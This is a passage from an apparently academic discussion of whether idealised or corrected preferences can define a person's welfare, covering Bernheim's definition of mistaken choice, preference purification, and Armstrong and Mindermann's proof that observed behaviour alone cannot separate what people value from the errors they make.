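Railton's view complicates premise 2. He holds that Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wants. He compares this with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed observer would give the right probability that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate, but the laws of physics, not her judgment, make that probability right. This makes Lonnie-Plus sound like Enoch's watch. But for Railton, the relevant facts are the ones Lonnie-Plus would use in deciding what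 to want in Lonnie's place. If Lonnie-Plus were indifferent to Lonnie's recovery, it is hard to see how dehydration could give Lonnie an interest in clear fluids. So preferences still help determine which facts matter, and Enoch can still ask why those preferences should be Lonnie-Plus's.

Most of the argument is over premise 3. Enoch considers several reasons for idealising. One is that it gives plausible verdicts, but he replies that many different theories could be made to give the same verdicts. Another is that we already trust our desires more when we know what we are choosing. He thinks we do so because we believe, perhaps wrongly, in values that are independent of us. He concedes that a theorist could propose to *revise* our ordinary idea of value, keeping the parts that can be defended. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories in this spirit, so the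 concession covers many of Enoch's main targets. The concession is less useful to the official, because if she adopts a revised definition of "good", she has to state it as a standard and tell the panel why they should use it.

Sobel's own reason for idealising is also the reason for the ice-cream rules. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option as it really is. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines. An accurate forecast, including how the marriage would feel, lets her form a desire about the real one. So idealising does track an independent fact, but that fact is what the marriage would be like, not whether it would be good.

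This seems to defeat premise 3. Wanting people to know what they are choosing is a reason to inform them that doesn't depend on any view about what they should choose. But it justifies only the conditions that make the forecast more accurate. It doesn't settle how often someone should picture the facts, or what to do if they forecast equally well in two moods but want different things in each.

Premise 4 also looks weak. Enoch thinks subjectivists start from the idea that a person's good must suit her as she actually is, so they would never idealise if actual desires gave the right verdicts. Sobel answers that butter pecan ice cream can suit someone who has never thought of trying it. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat and don't find the resulting desires alien. Some actual desires are more alien, such as an unwilling addict's craving for a cigarette. *Idealizing Still Not Off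 the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, again objects to philosophers who privilege some of our responses over others. But a subjectivist who counted every actual desire equally would have to count the addict's craving too.

Fumagalli instead justifies the conditions by saying that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people "higher welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. Enoch's dilemma applies to this defence more directly than to Sobel's. If the payoffs consist in satisfying informed preferences, the claim is nearly true by definition. If they consist in something else, such as health, informed preferences are good because they track health.

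Fumagalli could say that the payoffs are goals the person already has, and he gives an example of people whose ill-informed preferences keep them from their own goals. But then those goals are the standard, and the information only helps people reach them. The philosopher Donald Hubin defends a similar view. According to Sobel, Hubin gives authority to people's actual intrinsic desires, not to the desires they would have if idealised. On that view, Lonnie is mistaken but Owen is not.

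Elsewhere Fumagalli grants that working out people's informed preferences typically depends on normative assumptions about welfare. (The same issue arises when economists try to "purify" people's choices of error.) He attributes this to the concept of welfare, which is partly evaluative, rather than to his theory. This is a fair defence against rival theories, since someone who identifies welfare with pleasure also makes an evaluative assumption. But it means the official can't expect to work out Owen's informed preferences without assuming anything about what is good for him.

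### Owen and the untreatable cancer

Suppose Owen's doctor offers him a blood test for a cancer that nobody can treat. One in ten men Owen's age has it, and those who do will feel well for three years and then die. Owen has no affairs to settle and no plans that the result would change, but he wants the test just to know whether he has the cancer.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) note that some theorists require idealised preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others let idealisation change those values. This difference is enough to produce opposite verdicts on Owen.

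One version of the standard holds Owen's values fixed while he learns all the facts about the test and corrects any slips in his reasoning. He values knowing about his body more than he values peace of mind, and the test would give him that knowledge. So he still wants it, and by this standard his preference is not mistaken.

Under conditions closer to Brandt's, Owen learns the same facts, but every evening for a month he also pictures living for three years with a bad result, and his values may change as he does so. By the end of the month he cares much less about knowing and would rather not take the test, so by this standard his original preference is mistaken.

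Someone who favours fixed values will say that the month of evenings taught Owen nothing and only frightened him out of something he valued, while someone who favours Brandt's conditions will say that Owen didn't understand what he valued until he had spent time imagining it. Sobel's requirement of an accurate forecast would help if Owen had begun with a false picture, such as expecting to feel calm about a bad result. But suppose he had nursed his brother through the same three years and knew quite well how he would feel. His desire would then have survived an accurate picture on the first evening and faded by the thirtieth, and requiring accuracy doesn't settle how long a desire has to last.

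What Owen pictures each evening also matters. Nine men in ten would get a clear result, so perhaps he should spend nine evenings picturing relief for every one he spends picturing dread. His wish to know might then survive the month. Someone could object that this gives too little time to the outcome that matters most, but whether it does depends on how bad it is to know that you are dying.

Greaves and Lederman rule out conditions that one can justify only by a prior claim about what is better or worse for the person, such as the claim that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless. A theory that relied on such conditions would depend largely on some other account of the good. The official would break this rule if she chose the month of evenings because she thought peace of mind worth more than useless knowledge, or if she held Owen's values fixed because she thought the knowledge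 worth the dread. She could look for a neutral reason, for example that the month of evenings works more like conditioning than like learning. To use that reason, she would need to say when fear of a bad result stops being a response to the facts and becomes an effect of repetition.

She might instead let Owen choose the conditions. Sobel mentions Rosati's proposal to give authority to the desires we would have under conditions that we ourselves, at least when sober and aware, find authoritative. If Owen says a month of frightening evenings should not count, the standard is still his own. Being sober and aware is also a condition, but a mild one that few people would dispute. The bigger problem is that Owen's answer may depend on whether she asks him before or after the month.

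Idealising preferences requires no prior theory of the good for people like Lonnie. He would learn under any sensible set of conditions that milk will make him worse, so nobody has to choose between different sets. For Owen, the verdict depends on the conditions, so choosing them means choosing a standard. This standard still differs in kind from a list of good things, because the official can write down the conditions and show them to the panel before she knows what they imply about anyone's preferences. But Owen can ask why she chose them. If her only answer is that they give the right result in his case, she was already using another standard to judge which result was right.

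## How economists define mistakes without a theory of welfare

Economists who want to correct people's choices often call a choice mistaken if it conflicts with the person's *true preferences*, which they infer from the choices she made without mistakes. In 2016 the economist Douglas Bernheim pointed out that this is circular, because they can't identify the mistakes until they know her true preferences, and can't infer those preferences until they know which choices to leave out. Asking what she would prefer under ideal conditions avoids the circle, but someone then has to choose the conditions. Bernheim instead looks at what the person understood when she chose.

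### Boxes of fruit

Bernheim imagines Norma, who must choose between two closed boxes. The red one contains apples and the yellow one contains pears. She looked inside both earlier but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least.

Norma's ranking of the boxes is an *indirect judgment*, Bernheim's term for a judgment about things that matter only because of what they lead to. Her ranking of the fruits is a *direct judgment*, about outcomes she cares about for their own sake. The distinction resembles the one between instrumental and final preferences. Only Norma's indirect judgment was mistaken, and Bernheim claims that economic research has never found a fault in anyone's direct judgments. If an economist thinks Norma likes apples too much, Bernheim calls this a difference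 of opinion about what makes a good life, and he sees no objective reason to prefer the economist's opinion to hers.

He then defines a mistaken choice by two conditions.

1. The person chooses on the basis of a picture of her options and their outcomes that is inconsistent with the information available to her. Bernheim calls this *characterization failure*.
2. She could have taken another option, and would take it in settings where the failure does not occur.

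The second condition is there because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma liked pears better than apples, she would still be wrong about what was in the yellow box, but she would have picked the right box. Similarly, Ruth might keep the same ranking after her false belief was corrected.

Neither condition mentions true preferences, so the definition isn't circular. To apply it, an observer can ask Norma what she thinks is in the boxes, let her look inside and offer her the choice again. He doesn't need to know that she expected bananas, only that she had forgotten the pears and would otherwise have chosen the red box.

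Bernheim's other main example is the American visitor to London who knows that traffic comes from the right but looks only to the left and steps in front of a bus. Almost anyone would call this a mistake. Bernheim wants to reach that verdict without assuming the pedestrian's objectives or relying on how stupid the choice looks. He also doesn't rely on regret, which favours the person's later view over her earlier one. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may just see things differently now, but if she says she forgot about the pears, she has identified an error. For the pedestrian, the evidence would include his saying that he thought it was safe to cross, his having looked only one way, and what he does at similar crossings when he looks both ways.

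The words "information available to her" matter in some cases. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives Gertrude in *Hamlet* as an easy example of a mistaken choice, because she drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. If she had no information about the poison, her picture of her options was consistent with her information, so Bernheim's first condition, read literally, doesn't apply to her. Bernheim also describes the failure more loosely, as an "incorrectly informed" judgment, which does cover Gertrude. Ruth satisfies the first condition on either wording, since she had the analysts' figures in front of her. But a panel member who relied on a medical study that later turned out to be wrong would satisfy it only on the looser wording.

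### Choices that still conflict

Even after an economist sets aside the mistaken choices, those that remain may conflict. Someone who believes in true preferences has to keep looking for the error, but Bernheim doesn't, because he doubts that true preferences exist. He describes a moment when he is troubled about money, happy about his work, enjoying wine and itching from a mosquito bite. He weighs these feelings together into an overall sense of how well he is doing only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and how he weighs them may depend on what the occasion brings to mind.

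So he proposes a rule that allows for conflicting choices. One option is *unambiguously* better for a person than another if, among the choices that remain, she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Norma always takes an apple when there is one and never takes an orange when there is anything else. Between a pear and a banana, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. The rule then ranks apples best for her and oranges worst, but doesn't rank pears against bananas.

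Bernheim gives a theorem in support. No other rule meets all three of these requirements:

- it never produces a cycle;
- it ranks one option above another whenever the person never chooses the second with the first available;
- it never implies that she could have done better than a choice that survived the first step, since that would make the choice a mistake that the economist should already have removed.

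The rule can also work with sums of money. If someone will accept $3 for an object in one setting and $5 in another, and she misunderstands nothing in either, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. A policy that supplied the object for $2 would make her better off, and one that charged her $6 would make her worse off. If the charge were $4, the economist couldn't tell whether she would be better or worse off.

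Gaps like this occur in experiments. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes one in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Either group seems unlikely to have misunderstood anything about the mug. If a single student gave both valuations, Bernheim's rule would put the mug's worth to her somewhere between them.

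The official can also apply the rule to Owen, who wanted the test for an untreatable cancer on the first evening but not after a month of picturing a bad result. On Bernheim's approach, if Owen understood the test equally well throughout, she can count his choices from both evenings, and neither taking the test nor refusing it is unambiguously better for him. She doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between the two evenings, but she can't advise him either way.

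### A course in compound interest

Bernheim asks for strong evidence before anyone sets a choice aside. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that people buy less when shops post prices that include sales tax than when the tax is added at the till. They treated the purchases made without posted taxes as mistaken. Bernheim objects that their own exit survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Perhaps the shoppers forgot it when they took something off the shelf, which would be a mistake. But the study doesn't rule out another explanation, that the posted tax may have made them think about giving money to the government and so changed what they wanted.

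Bernheim thinks a 2015 study he carried out with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi does better. They gave different groups different lessons in personal finance, with one group as a control, and asked everyone to value pairs of equivalent investments, one described in simple terms and the other in complex terms. He illustrates the design with a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily for 15 days, and another that pays $24 in 15 days. The first pays 10 × 1.06¹⁵, or about $23.97, so the two differ by about three cents.

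Suppose Norman, another of Bernheim's characters, will pay 75 cents today for each dollar he expects in 15 days. He will then pay up to $18 for a simple promise of $24. A more complex investment starts at $10 and compounds at 6% a day, so it also returns about $24 after 15 days. But if Norman doesn't understand compounding and adds 6% of the original $10 each day, he will expect only $19 and pay no more than $14.25. The gap alone doesn't prove a mistake, because the two descriptions might have led him to weigh the future differently. So the researchers also test whether he understands compound interest. If he doesn't, they disregard his valuation of the complex investment and use his valuation of the simple one instead. By that measure, he can lose up to $3.75 if he turns down the complex investment at a price just above $14.25.

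The main course of lessons greatly improved people's understanding of compound interest, and they reported using what they had learned. They also valued the complex investments more highly, which countered the common tendency to underestimate compounding. But the lessons did not make people better off overall. Their choices responded only to the motivational parts of the course, so they raised their valuations whether or not these had been too low. Suppose one person undervalues the complex investment by $4 and another values it correctly. If a rousing lesson leads both to add $4, the first is now right, but the second overvalues it by $4.

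Judged only by test scores and the average change in behaviour, the course would have looked like a success. Bernheim and his colleagues could see the problem because they compared each person's choices with a standard taken from that same person. They didn't need to decide how patient Norman should be, because they defer to his direct judgment of 75 cents on the dollar.

### Two wordings and three values

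The experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people is harder to treat this way. When Tversky and Kahneman told 152 people that the sure programme would save 200, 72% chose it over the gamble. When they told another 155 people that 400 would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Each group saw only one wording, but if the groups were alike, at least half the people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

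Unless someone shows that these people misunderstood the numbers, their choices are not mistaken by Bernheim's definition, and his rule ranks neither programme above the other for a person who switches. Other economists want a ranking, so they have to rely on values that connect a person's choices with what is better for her. Here that must mean better in her own view, since the programmes save other people. Three especially important values refer to the *context* of a choice, meaning features that influence the choice but that the economist considers irrelevant, such as the wording here.

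- *Normative individualism* requires a link to the person's own choices. One option can be better for her than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in all of them.
- *Normative context-independence* says that what is better for her stays the same from one context to the next.
- *Consumer sovereignty* says that, in each context, whatever she chooses is better for her.

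An economist could accept consumer sovereignty, context-independence and individualism together if choices never varied with context. Someone who chose the sure programme under every wording would be better off with it under every wording, by any of these values. But a woman might choose the sure programme when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths. Consumer sovereignty then implies that the sure programme is better for her in the first context and the gamble is better in the second. This contradicts context-independence, which implies that the same programme is better for her in both contexts and that she chooses the worse one in one of them. Individualism can't resolve the conflict, because she chooses each programme in one of the contexts.

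Much of the dispute among economists is about which of these values to give up. Those who treat inconsistent choices as errors keep context-independence. Robert Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty and asks what opportunities people have, instead of what makes them better off. Kahneman at one time proposed adding up people's moment-to-moment pleasures and pains, and thought policies should improve these experiences even if people did not describe themselves as happier. Bernheim's approach keeps both context-independence and consumer sovereignty, but only for choices that don't conflict.

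Some economists conclude that, without a simple test for when to trust people's choices, theorists must state which values they rely on. They recommend developing a better account of error before looking for the right account of welfare. They propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty called *consumer autonomy*, which allows an economist to treat what a person chooses as better for her only if she knows about every irrelevant influence on her choice.

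For example, a voter thinks that only a candidate's political programme matters, but he is unknowingly swayed by how often one candidate appears on social media, where a team of supporters has inflated the candidate's visibility. Under consumer autonomy, the economist can't take this vote at face value. The voter would have to both know about the influence and accept it, since an addict may know exactly what draws him to a drug and still wish that it didn't. The practical advice is therefore to tell people what is influencing them, for instance by showing them both descriptions of the disease programmes, instead of guessing what they would choose without the influence.

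This leaves more of the decision to the person, but the economist still decides which influences to call irrelevant. The voter might say that a politician who can get noticed will get more done. If he is right, Smith's visibility isn't part of the context.

### The inner rational agent

Economists who keep context-independence often assume that people would choose consistently if they made no errors of reasoning. They try to reconstruct those preferences from people's actual choices, a method Hausman called *preference purification*. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, objects that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how that agent is supposed to reach its preferences, although psychologists can explain much about the shell.

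The paper tests the idea on Joe, a hypothetical cafeteria customer who chooses between cream cake and fruit by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made this kind of example famous, describe bad decisions as ones people would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. SuperReasoner is a hypothetical person who has all of these but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health, but these facts may not settle which is worth more to him overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning, and his choices will then depend on the display, just as Joe's do.

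The three economists accept that some choices are plainly mistaken. If two companies supply the same energy and a customer chooses the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it is safe to assume she wanted to pay less. There is no similar assumption we could use to rank cake and fruit.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports his example of Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can infer from this, he argued, that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so Joe prefers fruit in the relevant sense.

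Infante and colleagues reply by adding details to the story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. When he notices his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria and found he didn't have enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Hausman needs a reason to trust Joe's judgment at the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgment reflects his true self won't help, since his answer may depend on where he is when asked. Anyone who tries to merge Joe's two rankings faces some of the same obstacles as a committee whose members disagree, including Arrow's theorem.

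Another defence of purification draws on Broome's work on rationality. On this view, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes fitted together as rationality requires, for example if his preferences were transitive, however he would arrive at them. Suppose a billionaire offers you a fortune to believe that it is raining, that if it is raining the match is off, and that the match is on. If you would use the money to save humanity, you might conclude after careful deliberation that you should accept, but your beliefs would still be inconsistent. So we can say what consistent attitudes are without describing a reasoning process that produces them or assuming an inner agent who does the reasoning.

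This seems to answer the complaint about psychology. But the cafeteria manager still doesn't know what to put at the front, because Joe would be just as consistent if he always preferred cake as if he always preferred fruit. The stamp collector's cycle left a similar choice open.

Leonard Savage, who helped develop the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, once revised his own preferences after the economist Maurice Allais asked him about two pairs of gambles. In the first pair, Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate his own axioms. Savage then pictured the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets and saw that only eleven of the tickets mattered to the choice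 within each pair. In both pairs, the choice depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* does not dispute this revision, but argues that there is no reason to think it was the only correct one, since he could have kept the second preference and reversed the first.

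Johanna Thoma's work suggests that inconsistent choices may not need correcting. She points out that a person's desires, and how much each one matters, may not be precise enough to determine a single complete ranking. Joe may care about both pleasure and his health, but not in any exact proportion. If so, choosing cake on Monday and choosing fruit on Tuesday both fit what he cares about. Another person might make the same choices because he badly combines desires that do determine a ranking. An observer who sees only the choices may be unable to tell these two people apart, and there is a proof that behaviour alone can't separate what people value from the errors they make.

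By 2022 Hausman had given up on purifying preferences like Joe's. His new example is a friend, Mary, who is nearly diabetic and eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party. She knows the risks, and she regrets it the next morning. Hausman still thinks we can correct preferences that rest on false beliefs, as Gertrude's did. But Mary had no false belief, and he says that economists who look for her true preference are "inventing a preference ordering where none exists". Instead he openly adopts a modest standard of value, based on prudential rules of thumb. Healthier food is better for most people, so a cafeteria that displays it prominently will do little harm and will probably benefit many customers, even if the manager can't tell which ones.

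### What Bernheim's definition assumes

The objection to an inner rational agent has less force against Bernheim. He denies that people have underlying true preferences, and his rule allows the remaining choices to conflict. But he does use a standard, which is what the person would choose if she understood her options. Applying that standard may require assuming something about what is valuable.

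Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to direct judgments. The first, a widely shared moral claim, is that a person's views about her life are paramount because it is her life. The second is that only she can observe her own experience. This is a good reason to trust Norma about the taste of apples, but a weaker reason to trust her about an experience she has never had. Neither reason gives much support to Owen's view on screening, because he is choosing a programme for other people, and they are the ones who know what it is like to be breathless.

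The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is a harder test for Bernheim's definition. He has his facts right, and his ranking is a direct judgment, so Bernheim has to say that the man makes no mistake. Street would agree, and Parfit would disagree. The definition therefore commits Bernheim to one side of a dispute about value. He says openly that welfare economics has to start from general philosophical premises, and he grants that someone could argue against deferring to sadists. But he hopes to avoid a theory of what makes a life go well by relying on each person's own conception instead.

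Bernheim says that economists also can't avoid taking a stand on what people care about. If Norma wants fruit for its own sake, her choice between apples and pears is a direct judgment, and nobody may correct it. If she wants fruit for the pleasure of eating it, the choice is an indirect judgment, and she may be wrong about which she will enjoy more.

In his example, Norman orders a lunch for the following week. He chooses a salad if he orders at 1 pm, just after eating, and a sandwich if he orders at 4 pm, when he is hungry. These choices conflict if he cares only about what he eats, but they need not conflict if he also cares about when he orders, because the two meals and two ordering times then make four different options. Maurice explained away his cycle of holiday plans in the same way.

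Bernheim thinks economists can partly settle the matter by asking Norman, as Dreier would ask Maurice. But he also recommends assuming, as far as possible, that people don't care about the circumstances in which they choose. Without that assumption, a planner who has to order lunch for Norman couldn't use Norman's own orders as a guide. This gives economists a good reason to want the assumption to be true, but it isn't evidence that it is true of Norman.

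A wrong assumption here does less damage than it would in preference purification. If Norman does care about when he orders, an economist using Bernheim's rule will wrongly conclude that sandwiches and salads are not clearly ranked for him, but won't conclude that he made a mistake, because he misunderstood nothing. An economist who treats every conflict as an error would conclude that he did make one.

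The assumption matters more when the official uses the second condition. Suppose Ruth ranks screening first, hears a briefing on overdiagnosis and then ranks the lung course first. The official will say that the briefing removed a misunderstanding and revealed what Ruth wanted all along. But Ruth may have changed her ranking because she didn't want to disagree with an expert, or because the expert was eloquent. The people who took the course in compound interest also learned the facts, but the rhetoric changed their choices. The official has to show that Ruth's new ranking came from what she now understands, which she could do by asking Ruth to explain the ranking or by giving her the same figures without the expert in the room.

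If Ruth passes that test, the official can call her first ranking mistaken and tell the panel why, without saying how many cases of breathlessness are as bad as one death. The official can't do the same with Owen. He understands both programmes, so by Bernheim's definition he isn't mistaken, whatever the programmes are worth. Using that definition means deferring to his judgement, so an official who thinks he is wrong will have to argue about value.

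## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Bernheim avoids the circle between mistakes and true preferences partly by asking people what they believe. An observer who only watches someone can't work out what she wants, however long he watches, unless he assumes something about her wants or her rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer program infers people's goals from their behaviour, but the proof applies to any observer.

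### Cake and salad

Suppose a canteen offers Clara cake or salad every day, and she always takes cake. The obvious explanation, that she prefers cake, combines a claim about what she wants with a claim about how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann separate these claims with three definitions.

- A *policy*, π, gives the action a person takes in every situation she could face. Clara's policy is to take cake.
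- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it.
- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's reasoning, including her biases.

A planner p and a reward function R fit someone's behaviour π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person who wanted what R rewards and reasoned as p describes would do the same things. At least three very different pairs fit Clara's behaviour.

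| Clara might be | Value of cake | Value of salad | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a competent cake-lover | 1 | 0 | She takes what she values most |
| a perfectly inept salad-lover | −1 | 0 | She takes what she values least |
| someone who values neither | 0 | 0 | She takes cake, whatever she values |

The general proof also uses the planner that takes cake regardless of the reward function. This planner produces Clara's policy from any reward function, even one that values salad at 1 and cake at −1. So every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour under some planner, and the behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out.

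Watching Clara for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Changing the menu would teach us more if we knew that she was perfectly rational, but a perfectly inept person can choose badly from every menu. Her policy also covers what she tells us, since speaking is an action too. An inept salad-lover might say that she loves cake, because that would get her more cake.

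*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result about records of a person's past. Suppose two worlds would produce the same records, but the person would want different things done in each. Any method that uses only the records will have at least a 50% chance of error in one of the worlds, and more records of the same kind won't lower that minimum. The paper adds that direct and reliable statements of preference could distinguish the worlds, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would still need to know which statements are reliable.

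This ignorance can cause harm. Suppose a helper orders Clara's lunch without knowing whether she values cake at 1 and salad at −1, or the reverse. The wrong order loses her 2. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 in either case. No other method has a better worst case, because the expected losses in the two cases always add up to 2. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the greatest loss that any policy could cause under any reward function.

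### Why simplicity does not help

The inept salad-lover is a silly hypothesis, and it is natural to think that a preference for simple explanations, or Occam's razor, would get rid of her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. A program that reproduced a real person's behaviour would be enormous. But once we had one, we could turn it into any of these pairs with a few more lines:

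- value nothing, and do whatever the behaviour program does;
- value whatever the behaviour program does at 1 and everything else at 0, and choose the highest value;
- value whatever the behaviour program does at −1 and everything else at 0, and choose the lowest value.

No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. These *degenerate* pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, but they are useless for finding mistakes. If we explained the American pedestrian in London by the pair whose planner always chooses the highest-value action, we would have to conclude that he wanted to step in front of the bus.

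Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a believable explanation of behaviour contains a lot of information that is not in the behaviour, which makes it more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate what these people wanted from their error, we would have to know how much the digits had changed the price each person would pay, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We would also need a view about what is rational, and people disagree about that. Even people who think carefully about the gambles that led Savage to revise his preferences disagree about them.

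Simplicity also can't distinguish a believable explanation from its mirror image. Let −p be a planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then reasons exactly as p does. If we give it the reversed rewards −R, the two reversals cancel and the policy is the same as before. The person now wants the opposite of everything we thought she wanted, and the explanation has grown by about two minus signs. (Statisticians who estimate raters' accuracy from their answers alone can face a similar mirror image, in which the good and bad raters swap places.)

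### Limits of the result

The proof that every reward function fits is very short and hard to dispute. The claims about simplicity depend on more.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of Clara's behaviour is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long, and simplicity would then favour the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. However, anyone who designed a language to make the right explanation short would already have to know which explanation was right.

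A more serious gap in the argument is that the true explanation could be slightly shorter than the degenerate ones, which would make it much more probable. On a common version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit in a program halves the probability of the explanation, so ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. The true explanation could have this advantage if the shortest program for Clara's behaviour works by storing her real wants and biases and applying one to the other. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely because a believable explanation needs so much detail, but they call their view a conjecture. Even if they are wrong, the mirror image remains a problem, since which version is shorter might depend on whether the programming language records rewards or penalties.

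Even if one explanation is clearly the simplest, it might not be the right one to act on. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that Occam's razor is not evidently relevant to policy choice. The person ordering Clara's lunch wants to know which meal she would like, and it is unclear why a shorter program should be a better guide to that.

The result also applies only to outward behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and must call or fold against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, although they give her opposite aims. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code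 to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when her chances were good or when they were bad. But we would have to trust that the labels in the code were accurate, and a human brain has no such labels.

Finally, the proof assumes that a person has a true reward function, but Bernheim doubts that people have true preferences at all. If he is right, an observer may fail to find Clara's true preferences because she has none.

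### Normative assumptions

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what Clara wants is a fact about her, separate from whether it would be good for her to get it.

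Normative assumptions can be quite weak. Suppose a canteen puts cake at the front on five days and salad at the front on another five. Clara takes cake on all five cake days and on three of the salad days. If we assume that her tastes don't depend on the display and that she gets what she wants more than half the time, it follows that she prefers cake and made two mistakes. Neither assumption is about cake, health or pleasure, and if she had taken salad on eight days, the same assumptions would have led us to conclude that she prefers salad.

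Even the weak assumption that people usually get what they want can be false. Clara may be on a diet that she breaks on eight days out of ten, in which case we have mistaken her failures for her wants. The assumption is least safe for dieters and addicts, who are among the people we most often suspect of acting against their own preferences.

Another option is to give some of a person's choices more weight than others. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The same people then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and changed their choices to fit them. To call the original choices mistakes, we have to assume that the rules people endorse and their revised choices are better evidence of what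 they want than their first choices. This assumption doesn't require a view about which lotteries are good.

### Bets on a fair coin

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin are more optimistic about learning from choices. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes their method, which starts with a minimal assumption about what people want, uses it to infer what they believe, and then compares those beliefs with the facts.

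For example, someone watches a fair coin land heads six times in a row and can then bet on the next toss. A correct bet on heads has a 55% chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on tails has a 45% chance. She bets on tails. If she wants the dollar and her liking for money doesn't depend on the coin, she must think that the probability of tails, t, satisfies 0.45t > 0.55(1 − t), which means that t is above 55%. If she also bets on heads after a run of tails, she seems to believe in the *gambler's fallacy*, the idea that after a run of one side the other is due.

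We can use her mistake to learn about her tastes. Suppose that after six heads, she would rather get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the reverse. She thinks tails is more likely, so she must prefer blueberries. If we had assumed that her beliefs were correct, we could not have explained why she cared which berry went with which side.

With this method, we can also tell when she would be better off with different options. In an earlier paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who has seen a coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If the coin is fair, the bet she turns down is worth $105 on average and the one she takes is worth $102.50. Suppose she were offered the same two bets on a new coin she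 had not watched, with the lower prize in each cut by a dollar. She would then choose the better bet, worth $104.50, so she is better off with the new coin even though its bets pay less on average. The economists' only assumption about what is good for her is that more money makes her better off.

Someone could still claim that she enjoys betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that an economist can always invent preferences that make her choices rational. They reject such preferences as "wacky" and prefer to explain her choices by the gambler's fallacy, because that theory is simpler and also predicts what she will do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity alone is not enough to separate values from errors, but Kőszegi and Rabin have already assumed that she wants money whatever the coin does, which rules out her wanting to lose it. Simplicity is more useful once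 an assumption like that has excluded explanations that reverse her preferences.

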